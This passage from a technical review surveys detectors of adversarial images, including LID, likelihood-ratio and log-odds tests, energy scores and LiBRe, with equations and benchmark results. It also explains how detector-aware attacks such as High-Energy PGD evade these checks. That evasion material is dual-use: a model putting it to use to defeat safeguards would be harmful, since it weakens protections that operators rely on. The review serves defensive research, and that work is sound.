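| C&W | BIM | 1.000 | 53.2% |
| FGSM | C&W | 0.520 | 50.5% |
| DeepFool | AutoAttack | 0.278 | 38.4% |

Detectors transfer between similar attacks, such as BIM and PGD or C&W and DeepFool. In the third row, the detector trained on C&W ranked every BIM image above every natural one, but its accuracy was close to guessing because its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender without BIM examples would have no obvious way to correct the threshold.

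The last row is worse than guessing, although the result varied widely between runs. The effect is clearer and more consistent for the original LID with logistic regression. When trained on DeepFool examples from ImageNet and tested on PGD examples, that detector had an AUROC of 0.003, which means it gave PGD images lower suspicion scores than almost all natural images. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary and PGD continues well past it, and the two evidently shift the estimates in opposite directions. This supports the explanation suggested above for the failure of mixed-confidence training, though Lorenz and colleagues did not test that case.

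### LID in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new detectors with LID. Deng and colleagues did so for LiBRe on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues included LID in their 2024 comparison on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on faces. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists it among the established methods in a study that covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images altered by Diff-PGD. The new method in that study matches or exceeds its baselines on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and BIM, but needs further work in more difficult settings. LID is thus not the only detector whose results differ between small and large images.

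Opinions of the original detector have become less favourable. *Protego* (2025), which presents a detector for vision transformers (image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches), says that LID and similar methods generalise poorly and are weak against attackers who adapt to them. Although this criticism comes from a paper on a competing method, it agrees with the measurements of Lu and colleagues and the transfer results for multiLID.

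Other recent papers apply LID to text and speech. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with a measure of curvature to detect adversarial prompts, texts written to make a language model misbehave. The result depends on how the defender represents a prompt as a vector and on which other prompts count as its neighbours. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures LID layer by layer in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It compares adversarial perturbations with harmless ones at the same signal-to-noise ratio, which is a useful control because a high LID alone shows only that an input is unusual.

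*GradID* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of the network's gradients instead of its activations. It starts from the hypothesis that natural inputs have the higher value, whereas Ma and colleagues proposed that adversarial inputs do when the dimension is estimated from activations. The two hypotheses do not contradict each other, since they concern different vectors, but a higher intrinsic dimension is evidently not a general mark of adversarial inputs.

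## 2019 to 2023: Tests based on likelihood ratios and energy

If a defender knew how probable every image was as a natural input and as an adversarial one, a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 would give the best possible detector. Nobody knows either distribution for photographs, so practical detectors need a substitute they can compute. From 2019 on, several researchers tried to build one from the outputs that the protected classifier already produces.

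### The best test when both densities are known

Let $p_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)$ be the probability density of natural inputs and $p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$ that of adversarial ones. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)},$$

and the likelihood-ratio test flags $x$ if $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

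The reason is that flagging an image adds its natural probability to the false alarm rate and its adversarial probability to the detection rate. $\Lambda$ is the ratio of the adversarial probability to the natural one, so the defender detects the most adversarial images for a fixed false alarm rate by flagging the images with the largest $\Lambda$ first.

Suppose that all images fall into three groups of equal size:

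| Group | Share of natural inputs | Share of adversarial inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| B | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| C | 98.5% | 39% | 0.4 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood-ratio test flags group A and catches 60% of adversarial inputs. A test that flags the images that are rarest among natural ones would start with group B, which accounts for half of the allowed false positives. It could then flag only half of group A, and would catch 31% of adversarial inputs in total. Kernel density, the measure that LID was meant to improve on, can have this problem because it measures only how rare an image is among natural ones.

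### How a classifier estimates the ratio

A defender can estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Suppose a classifier learns to separate natural from adversarial inputs, and a share $\pi$ of its training set is adversarial. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, its output would be the true probability that $x$ is adversarial. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{adv}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{nat}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

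The left side is the classifier's log-odds. The right side is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends only on the mixture in the training set. The constant does not change the order of the images, so it does not affect the AUROC, and adjusting the threshold can account for it.

The proportion of adversarial inputs matters to anyone who reads a classifier's output as a probability. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images gives an image a 99% probability of being adversarial, the likelihood ratio is 99. In a system where 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, the correct probability for the same image is about 9%.

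LID's trained classifier is an estimate of this kind, but it is restricted because it uses one number per layer instead of the image.

### The attacker chooses one of the densities

The lemma takes $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ as given, but the attacker chooses it. A detector trained on FGSM examples estimates the likelihood ratio for FGSM. The lemma guarantees nothing about how well that detector will do against C&W, which produces a different distribution. The LID detector that Lorenz and colleagues trained on DeepFool performed badly when they tested it on PGD. A single test could be the best against every attack only if the best test for each attack flagged the same images.

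An attacker who knows the test can also look for images with a low ratio. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) demonstrated this with PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a likelihood to every image. PGD examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 had much lower likelihoods than natural images, so a simple threshold caught them. But images optimised for both a wrong label and a high likelihood fooled the classifier and had higher likelihoods than the natural images they came from.

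An attacker who could reproduce the natural density would make the ratio 1 everywhere, and no test would do better than chance. Real attackers have less freedom because their images must fool the model and usually stay within a perturbation budget. How much freedom remains has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the lemma.

### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test that uses random noise to check how stable the network's decision is, without estimating densities. The odds in the title are log-odds between two classes of the protected network, such as cat and dog, not between adversarial and natural inputs.

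Let $f_y(x)$ be the network's output for class $y$ before the softmax. The log-odds of class $z$ against class $y$ are $f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$. If $y$ is the predicted class, the log-odds are negative for every other class. Random noise changes them only a little for a natural image, since networks are trained to tolerate noise. Roth and colleagues conjectured that an adversarial perturbation is much more fragile, because the attack fits it closely to one image. Noise would then partly undo the perturbation and shift the log-odds back towards the correct class.

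The test runs as follows:

1. Run the input $x$ through the network and record the predicted class $y$.
2. Add random noise $\eta$ to $x$ and run the noisy copy through the network.
3. For every other class $z$, compute the shift $g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$.
4. Standardise the shift by subtracting the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$. Both come from natural training images of class $y$. This step is necessary because some pairs of classes, being easy to confuse, shift more than others.
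5. Average the standardised shifts over many noisy copies to get $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$.
6. Flag the input if $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for at least one class $z$.

Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog, with outputs of 8 for dog and 6 for cat. With noise added, the outputs average 7 and 6.2, so the log-odds of cat against dog rise from −2 to −0.8, a shift of 1.2. If natural dog pictures shift by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardised shift is about 3.7, and a threshold of 3 would flag the picture. The class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most, here cat, is also a guess at the correct label. Noise alone would not have corrected the label, because dog still has the higher output.

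Roth and colleagues drew uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, made 256 noisy copies of the input for each combination of noise type and strength, and took a vote across the combinations. This takes a lot of compute because every copy needs its own pass through the network. They observed no large loss in performance when they used only the best combination and fewer copies.

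They also looked into why the test works. On average, the distance from a PGD example on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 to its original image was only 7.5% of the distance to its nearest other neighbour in the dataset. Noise is therefore more likely to push it towards the original class than towards any other. The adversarial examples were also slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than natural images, at 0.37 against 0.27, which suggests that the test does not merely pick out images close to a boundary.

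The main experiments used PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
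| ImageNet | VGG11 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Unlike LID, the test did better on ImageNet than on small images. With the 7-layer network on CIFAR-10, it also caught 96.1% of examples from PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of C&W examples, at a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack. That is true of the means and standard deviations in step 4, but they chose the thresholds on a held-out set that included adversarial examples.

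A detector-aware attack computed each PGD step on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the perturbation would remain effective under the noise. Detection rates fell to between 71% and 81%, at false-positive rates of 3% to 5%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that the test later failed against detector-aware attackers who ran PGD with an objective designed for the test.

Later work kept the idea of probing an input with altered copies, but not the original test. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures how unstable a network's outputs are when the defender modifies the input and combines this with a measure of inconsistency between the network's layers.

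### Energy from a classifier's outputs

Any probability density can take the form

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx,$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy, a number that is low where the density is high. The normalising constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Calculating it means integrating over all possible images, which is impossible in practice. A CIFAR-10 image alone has 3,072 pixel values.

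Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that an ordinary classifier already defines an energy. The softmax turns the outputs into class probabilities by dividing $e^{f_y(x)}$ by the sum of these terms over all classes. They read $e^{f_y(x)}/Z$ as the joint density of the image and the label. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone, and hence

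$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

The class probabilities do not determine this energy. Outputs of (5, 1, 0) and (105, 101, 100) give the same probabilities, but their energies are about −5 and −105. Standard training adjusts only the probabilities, so nothing forces the energy of a standard classifier to follow the real density of images. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier to model the density as well. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

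Researchers first used energy to recognise outliers, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the network's training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, that low energy indicates a familiar input and high energy an unfamiliar one. Even for this purpose, the energies of standard classifiers need some correction. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes have larger outputs than others whatever the image, and subtracts each class's average output before computing the energy.

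### Why an attack can lower the energy

If adversarial examples were unfamiliar in the same sense as outliers, a test for high energy would catch them. A small calculation shows the problem. A natural image has outputs (5, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Its energy is

$$-\ln(e^5 + e^1 + e^0) = -\ln 152.1 \approx -5.0.$$

An attack changes the outputs to (1, 12, 0), and the energy becomes

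$$-\ln(e^1 + e^{12} + e^0) \approx -12.0.$$

By this measure, the attacked image is about 1,070 times as probable as the natural one, so a test that flags high energy misses it.

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found this pattern in real networks. They ran untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label, with a budget of 8/255. The adversarial images had much lower energy than the natural ones, and their energy kept falling with more steps, even after the classifier's accuracy had reached zero.

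The cross-entropy loss accounts for the fall. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, write it as a difference between two energies:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -f_y(x) + \ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} = E(x,y) - E(x),$$

where $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$ is the joint energy of the image and its correct label. An untargeted attack raises the loss, and it can do so by raising the joint energy, by lowering $E(x)$, or both. In the example above, the joint energy rises from −5 to −1 and $E(x)$ falls from −5.0 to −12.0, so the loss grows from about 0.02 to 11.

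Beadini and Masi reversed the usual test by flagging inputs with low rather than high energy. The detector needs no training beyond the choice of a threshold and adds almost no computation.

| Dataset | Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | PGD, 8/255 | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| Imagenette | PGD, 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD, 8/255 | 85.5% | 1.2% |

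Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For comparison, Beadini and Masi quote a 94.4% detection rate for LID against PGD on CIFAR-10, with a 1.8% false-positive rate. They took this figure from the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues rather than measuring it on their own network, so a gap of four points does not mean much.

### Attacks that leave the energy unchanged or raise it

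Low energy marks one family of attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss $E(x,t) - E(x)$ for a chosen wrong class $t$, so its gradient pushes $E(x)$ up. Mirza and colleagues measured the energies of several attacks on a standard WideResNet for CIFAR-10. Untargeted PGD and APGD shifted the energy down, while targeted APGD shifted it up. The energies for C&W and Square (the part of AutoAttack that only queries the network's outputs) overlapped completely with those of natural images.

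C&W has this effect because its objective compares the output of one class with its strongest competitor and contains no term for the total. If it changes the outputs from (5, 1, 0) to (4.2, 4.3, 0), the label becomes wrong, but the energy only moves from −5.02 to −4.95. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high energies would catch many targeted and untargeted attacks, but not C&W or Square. Where the energy distributions of clean and adversarial inputs coincide, their likelihood ratio is 1, so no threshold on the energy can separate them.

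Attackers who know about the detector can also control the energy directly. Beadini and Masi built such an attack themselves, High-Energy PGD, which maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y) + \lambda E(x')$$

with $\lambda = 1.2$. The extra term cancels the pull towards low energy. On Imagenette the energies of adversarial and natural images then largely overlapped, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero, only a little more gradually than under ordinary PGD.

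A test that flags high energy does no better against an attacker who targets it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors, using each detector's own suspicion score. At a budget of 8/255, the energy test had an AUROC of 0.019 on CIFAR-10, 0.070 on SVHN and 0.012 on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. Between 97.0% and 99.9% of the successful adversarial examples passed the detector. AUROCs this close to zero mean that nearly all the attacked images had lower energy than the natural ones. Reversing the test would catch these images, but the attacker would then switch to something like High-Energy PGD.

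Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second classifier as a detector, using attacks aimed at the detector itself. It reached AUROC scores of about 0.8 and caught 39% to 47% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.01. Most of the protection therefore came from this training, and it did not extend far beyond the kind of attack used. About 95% of examples from a C&W-style attack with an $\ell_2$ budget evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

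The energy test can even miss images that a person would reject at once. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines perturbations that destroy the recognisable content of an image. In its CIFAR-10 tests on examples made with a vision transformer, the energy test detected 0% in all five settings, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A test based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of natural images, detected up to 50% in the same settings and up to 100% with features from a ResNet-18. The features evidently contained information that was lost when the outputs were reduced to a single energy value.

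A defender can also train an energy function specifically for detection. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) had already trained an image generator using a classifier that separates real samples from generated ones, and treated the classifier's output as an energy. If the classifier is ideal and the two groups are equally large, this energy equals the log of the density ratio between generated and real samples, by the same Bayes calculation as before. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) trains a separate network layer by layer to push the energies of natural and adversarial inputs apart. It reports AUROC scores above 0.9 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and its method needs no access to the protected classifier. But an energy function trained on attack examples has the same problem as the likelihood ratio, because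 the attacker can use attacks that are not in the training set.

### From energy to the score

A point can have high density and still be atypical. If a narrow peak stands in an otherwise empty region, the region contains little probability and samples almost never come from it. The density changes quickly around such a peak, so Grathwohl and colleagues used the length of the gradient of $\ln p(x)$ to measure how atypical a point is. This worked much better than the density itself for models trained as energy-based models, but it was unreliable for other generative models.

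This gradient is the score. Taking the logarithm of $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$ and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x \ln p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x) - \nabla_x \ln Z = -\nabla_x E(x).$$

The constant $Z$ is the same for every image, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero and the score does not depend on it. For a classifier, the score is the average of the gradients of its outputs, weighted by the class probabilities. A diffusion model, such as the one in EPS-AD, estimates the score of natural images without first computing an energy.

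## 2021: LiBRe, detection by disagreement among network versions

LiBRe scores how suspicious an input is by measuring how much 20 versions of the protected network's last layers disagree about it. It does not compute a likelihood ratio between natural and adversarial inputs, or estimate a density or an energy. The idea of using disagreement comes from Bayesian neural networks, which researchers had tried as detectors for several years before Deng and colleagues built a version that needed little enough computation for large networks.

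### Networks with a distribution over weights

Ordinary training produces a single value for every weight in a network. Many other settings of the weights would fit the training data about as well, and chance largely decides which one the training arrives at. A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that the developer chooses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior:

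$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Weights that explain the training labels well get a high posterior probability. To classify an image, the developer draws $T$ settings of the weights from the posterior and averages the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x; w^{(t)})$$

The sampled networks should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, because training forces them to agree only where there are data. The same happens if we fit a straight line to slightly noisy training points that all lie between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The lines $y = x$ and $y = 0.1 + 0.8x$ are never more than 0.1 apart in that range, so both can fit the points about equally well, but at $x = 10$ they predict 10 and 8.1.

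Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, which differs from ambiguity in the input itself. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 would get about the same split prediction from every sampled network, so disagreement would be low even though each prediction was uncertain.

Using disagreement to detect attacks requires a further assumption. Deng and colleagues treat an adversarial example as a special kind of unfamiliar input, while accepting that the shift may be too small for a person to see. But unlike the point at $x = 10$, an adversarial image lies within a small ball around a natural image. The sampled networks could still differ there, because training data arguably do little to constrain them in directions leading away from natural images. However, perturbations computed on one network often fool others, so the sampled networks could all agree on the same mistake.

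Also, in practice, nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly. The most faithful method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws samples that approach the true posterior as the computation continues. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts the method's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, and the ResNet-50 that LiBRe protects on ImageNet has about 25 million.

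Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w \mid \theta)$ and adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w\mid\theta)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i; w)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w\mid\theta)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the $n$ training examples. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. A common choice of $q$, known as the mean-field approximation, gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Monte Carlo dropout, the method behind the Bayesian uncertainty scores that Ma and colleagues compared with LID, takes even less computation. It treats a network with random neurons switched off as a sample from the posterior.

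Deep ensembles train several complete networks from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, lists ensembles and last-layer methods as separate families. LiBRe combines the two by making an ensemble of only the last few layers.

### Twenty versions of the last block

Deng and colleagues had several complaints about earlier Bayesian networks. They took long to train, often classified less accurately than ordinary networks, and tended to produce samples that were all close to one solution, which makes their disagreement a poor guide. LiBRe therefore starts from a network that somebody has already trained:

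1. Take the trained network and make 20 copies of its last block of layers before the output. The copies start with the same weights, and all other layers remain shared.
2. For each image in a minibatch, pick one copy at random and compute the classification loss with that copy.
3. Add uniform random noise to the same images. Run each noisy image through two different copies and measure the distance between their features.
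4. Update the weights to improve the classification and to push the features of the noisy images apart, up to a limit.
5. Repeat for a few passes through the training data. Deng and colleagues used six for ImageNet and four for faces.

In variational inference terms, $q$ gives each of the 20 versions a probability of 1/20 and everything else zero. With this $q$ and a bell-shaped prior, the penalty term reduces to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small.

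Step 2 is also needed for the noise term in step 4 to work. The copies begin with identical weights, so their features are identical, and the gradient of a squared distance is zero where the distance is zero. The noise term therefore cannot separate the copies until they differ, which happens because each copy learns from different images.

Deng and colleagues also considered assigning one copy to the whole minibatch. That separates the copies as well, but the shared layers receive their gradient through a different copy at every step, which makes training erratic. Assigning a copy to each image instead lets the shared layers learn from many copies at once.

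A new image passes once through the shared layers and then through all 20 copies of the last block, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. LiBRe averages the copies' predictions to produce the network's answer and uses the spread of their features as the suspicion score. In the paper's timings, LiBRe was slightly slower than the original network and orders of magnitude faster than Bayesian methods that resample the whole network.

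### The suspicion score

Let $z^{(t)}$ be the feature vector that version $t$ produces for an image. The suspicion score is the variance of these vectors, summed over their entries:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z^{(t)}\rVert_2^2 - T\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z^{(t)}\Big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

For example, if three versions of the network give 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for a single feature, the mean is 1.0, the squared deviations add up to 0.02, and dividing by 2 gives a variance of 0.01. If they give 0.2, 1.4 and 2.0, the mean is 1.2, the squared deviations add up to 1.68, and the variance is 0.84.

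The second value is above 0.5, the threshold Deng and colleagues used in training on ImageNet because natural images usually had a lower variance. This threshold sets how much training makes the versions disagree on noisy images. A defender has to choose a separate threshold for rejecting inputs.

The features come from inside the network, so the score does not require class probabilities. This matters for face recognition, where a system compares feature vectors and the images may show people not in its training data, and for object detection, where the output includes positions as well as labels.

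### Does random noise cover all attacks?

Up to this point the training has not mentioned attacks, and Deng and colleagues did not expect Bayesian uncertainty alone to catch them. Their added term is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \min\Big(\big\lVert \tilde z_i^{(a)} - \tilde z_i^{(b)}\big\rVert_2^2,\; \gamma\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the minibatch, $\tilde z_i^{(a)}$ and $\tilde z_i^{(b)}$ are the features that two different versions produce for the noisy image, and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Training maximises $\mathcal{R}$ together with the accuracy of the classification. Once the squared distance reaches $\gamma$, pushing the versions further apart brings no gain. Deng and colleagues admit that the result is no longer quite a Bayesian posterior, since nothing in Bayes' rule demands disagreement on noisy images.

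The LiBRe paper justifies the term by saying that uniformly perturbed images encompass all kinds of adversarial examples. For attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this is right as a statement about which images are possible. Uniform noise can move the image to any point in a box of side $2\epsilon$ centred on the original, and every adversarial example within the budget lies in that box.

But training uses only random draws from the box, and these hardly ever resemble an attack. The box contains the corner that an attacker would choose, but no realistic amount of sampling would find it. For the linear neuron in Goodfellow's argument, with weights that all have the same magnitude $a$, FGSM shifts the response by $\epsilon\, a\, d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With uniform noise, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon\, a\sqrt{d/3}$. The FGSM shift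 is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 672 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for ResNet-50, with its 150,528 values. A real network is not a single linear neuron, but the calculation shows how much weaker random noise can be than an attack from the same box.

The box also does not contain every adversarial input. An $\ell_2$ limit lets an attacker change some pixels by more than $\epsilon$, and generative and physical attacks may not limit pixel changes at all. LiBRe still did well against $\ell_2$ attacks in the experiments, which suggests that its success does not depend on the box containing the adversarial inputs.

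A more likely explanation is that the noise term makes the last block sensitive to unnatural fine texture, which gradient-based attacks also leave behind. Consistent with this, the *Appendix for LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the noise was blurred with a probability of 3% during ImageNet training, to add smoother patterns and make the detector sensitive to more kinds of perturbation. If the explanation is correct, the detector could miss an attack that leaves a different kind of trace.

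LiBRe is trained to treat noisy images as suspicious, whereas LID's training set labels them as harmless. The noise used to train LiBRe on ImageNet has a standard deviation between about 5 and 18 brightness levels out of 255, so LiBRe might well flag an ordinary grainy photograph.

### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used a ResNet-50 and ten attacks with a budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks ran for 20 steps. TIM, the translation-invariant method, smooths the gradient before each step so that the perturbation transfers better. The attacker had access to all 20 versions and attacked their averaged prediction, but did not try to keep the features close together.

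The baselines include kernel density, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference on the last layers only. LID and kernel density used a separate detector for each attack, trained on examples of that attack. The numbers are AUROC scores.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field, last layers | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.639 | 0.846 | 0.607 | 0.029 | 1.000 |
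| BIM | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| C&W | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.738 | 0.985 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| MIM | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| TIM | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| DIM | 0.624 | 0.762 | 0.628 | 0.021 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, $\ell_2$ | 0.633 | 0.846 | 0.577 | 0.251 | 0.995 |
| BIM, $\ell_2$ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
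| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.946 | 0.993 |

LID scores higher on seven of the ten attacks, but never by more than 0.016. LiBRe scores higher on FGSM, its $\ell_2$ version and DIM, by much larger margins. LiBRe's lowest score is 0.983, compared with 0.762 for LID. Deng and colleagues argue that the worst case matters most, which seems right for a defender who cannot choose the attack. LiBRe also used no adversarial examples in training.

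However, LiBRe was trained with approximate knowledge of the test attacks' strength. Its training noise ranged from half to twice their budget, a range that a real defender would have to guess. The attack budget of 16/255 was also large. Wang and colleagues later re-tested LiBRe against attacks that mostly had a budget of 4/255.

According to the appendix, the attack in the C&W row used the C&W loss with BIM's step procedure and the full budget, instead of searching for the smallest successful perturbation. That may be why LID scores 0.999 here, while Lorenz and colleagues measured at most 0.66 for it against C&W on ImageNet. LiBRe's score of 0.985 is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects minimal perturbations.

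LiBRe did not reduce the network's classification accuracy. The network's first guess was correct for 76.19% of test images with LiBRe, compared with 76.13% without it. Monte Carlo dropout, which required training from scratch, reached 74.86%.

### Transferred attacks, faces and object detection

In a second test on ImageNet, the attacker computed the perturbations on a ResNet-152 and sent the images to the protected ResNet-50. LiBRe scored 1.000 against PGD, MIM and DIM, and 0.982 against TIM. Monte Carlo dropout scored between 0.605 and 0.723. Mean-field inference on the last layers scored as low as 0.018, which means its sampled networks agreed more closely on the attacked images than on natural ones.

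This gap is stronger evidence for LiBRe's claim to generality than the main table, where most of the baselines were already close to perfect on iterative attacks. In an additional test in the appendix, LiBRe had an AUROC of 0.969 against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network's outputs.

For face recognition, Deng and colleagues used a network trained on the CASIA-WebFace collection with three training losses. Given two photographs of the same person, the attacker altered one so that its features moved away from the other's. Averaged over the test collections, LiBRe's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every pairing of the nine attacks with the three losses. Recognition accuracy changed by at most 0.34 percentage points in either direction.

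Monte Carlo dropout again matched LiBRe on most iterative attacks but scored lower on FGSM and DIM, down to 0.660. The comparison is not quite even because, due to limited memory, the attacks on the dropout network targeted its ordinary features instead of the average over its samples.

Object detection proved harder. Deng and colleagues applied LiBRe to the three output heads of a YOLOv5 detector, using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. The attack raised a combined loss to make the network mislabel or miss objects.

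| Measure on COCO | Original network | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|
| mAP@.5 | 0.559 | 0.545 |
| mAP@.5:.95 | 0.357 | 0.344 |
| AUROC, FGSM | – | 0.957 |
| AUROC, BIM | – | 0.936 |
| AUROC, PGD | – | 0.972 |
| AUROC, MIM | – | 0.966 |

mAP@.5, mean average precision at 0.5, rates how well the network finds and labels objects. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The second measure averages over stricter overlap requirements as well. Both fell, so the abstract's promise of protection at a low cost holds less well here than on ImageNet. The scores are still good for a task that few detectors of the time could handle at all, although there is no rival in the table to compare them with.

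### Which part of the method does the work

Deng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests with parts of the method changed. The scores are again AUROC.

| Variant | FGSM | C&W | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe, complete | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, variance of class probabilities | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |
| LiBRe, one version per minibatch | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
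| Mean-field, last layers, no noise term | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 |
| Mean-field, last layers, with noise term | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The noise term alone raises the simpler Bayesian baseline from 0.029 to 0.990 on FGSM and from 0.021 to 0.989 on DIM. The 20 separate versions then add 0.010 on FGSM and 0.064 on C&W. Deng and colleagues report no run of LiBRe without the noise term, so we can't say how well its disagreement would work if it came from Bayesian training alone. Judging by the baseline, it would probably not work very well.

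The noise term is not always enough. With the term but only one network version per minibatch, LiBRe scored just 0.433 on FGSM, so randomly assigning images to versions evidently matters a great deal.

The detector fails against C&W and PGD if it measures disagreement in the class probabilities instead of the features. Suppose three versions of the network assign probabilities of 0.9998, 0.9999 and 0.9999 to the same wrong class. The variance of these probabilities is almost zero, even if the features behind them are quite different. Deng and colleagues explain that the softmax discards information that has no bearing on the label.

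*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) later found that most attacks produce confident wrong answers, and that the confidence tends to grow with attack strength. A detector that looks for low confidence in the final probabilities would therefore do worst against the strongest attacks.

### Attackers who know about LiBRe

In the appendix, Deng and colleagues also tested LiBRe against an attacker who knows the detector. They added a term to each attack's objective that rewards low feature variance, so the altered image has to fool the classifier and keep the network versions in agreement.

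| Attack | Detector-unaware AUROC | Detector-aware AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.9996 |
| BIM | 0.984 | 0.2374 |
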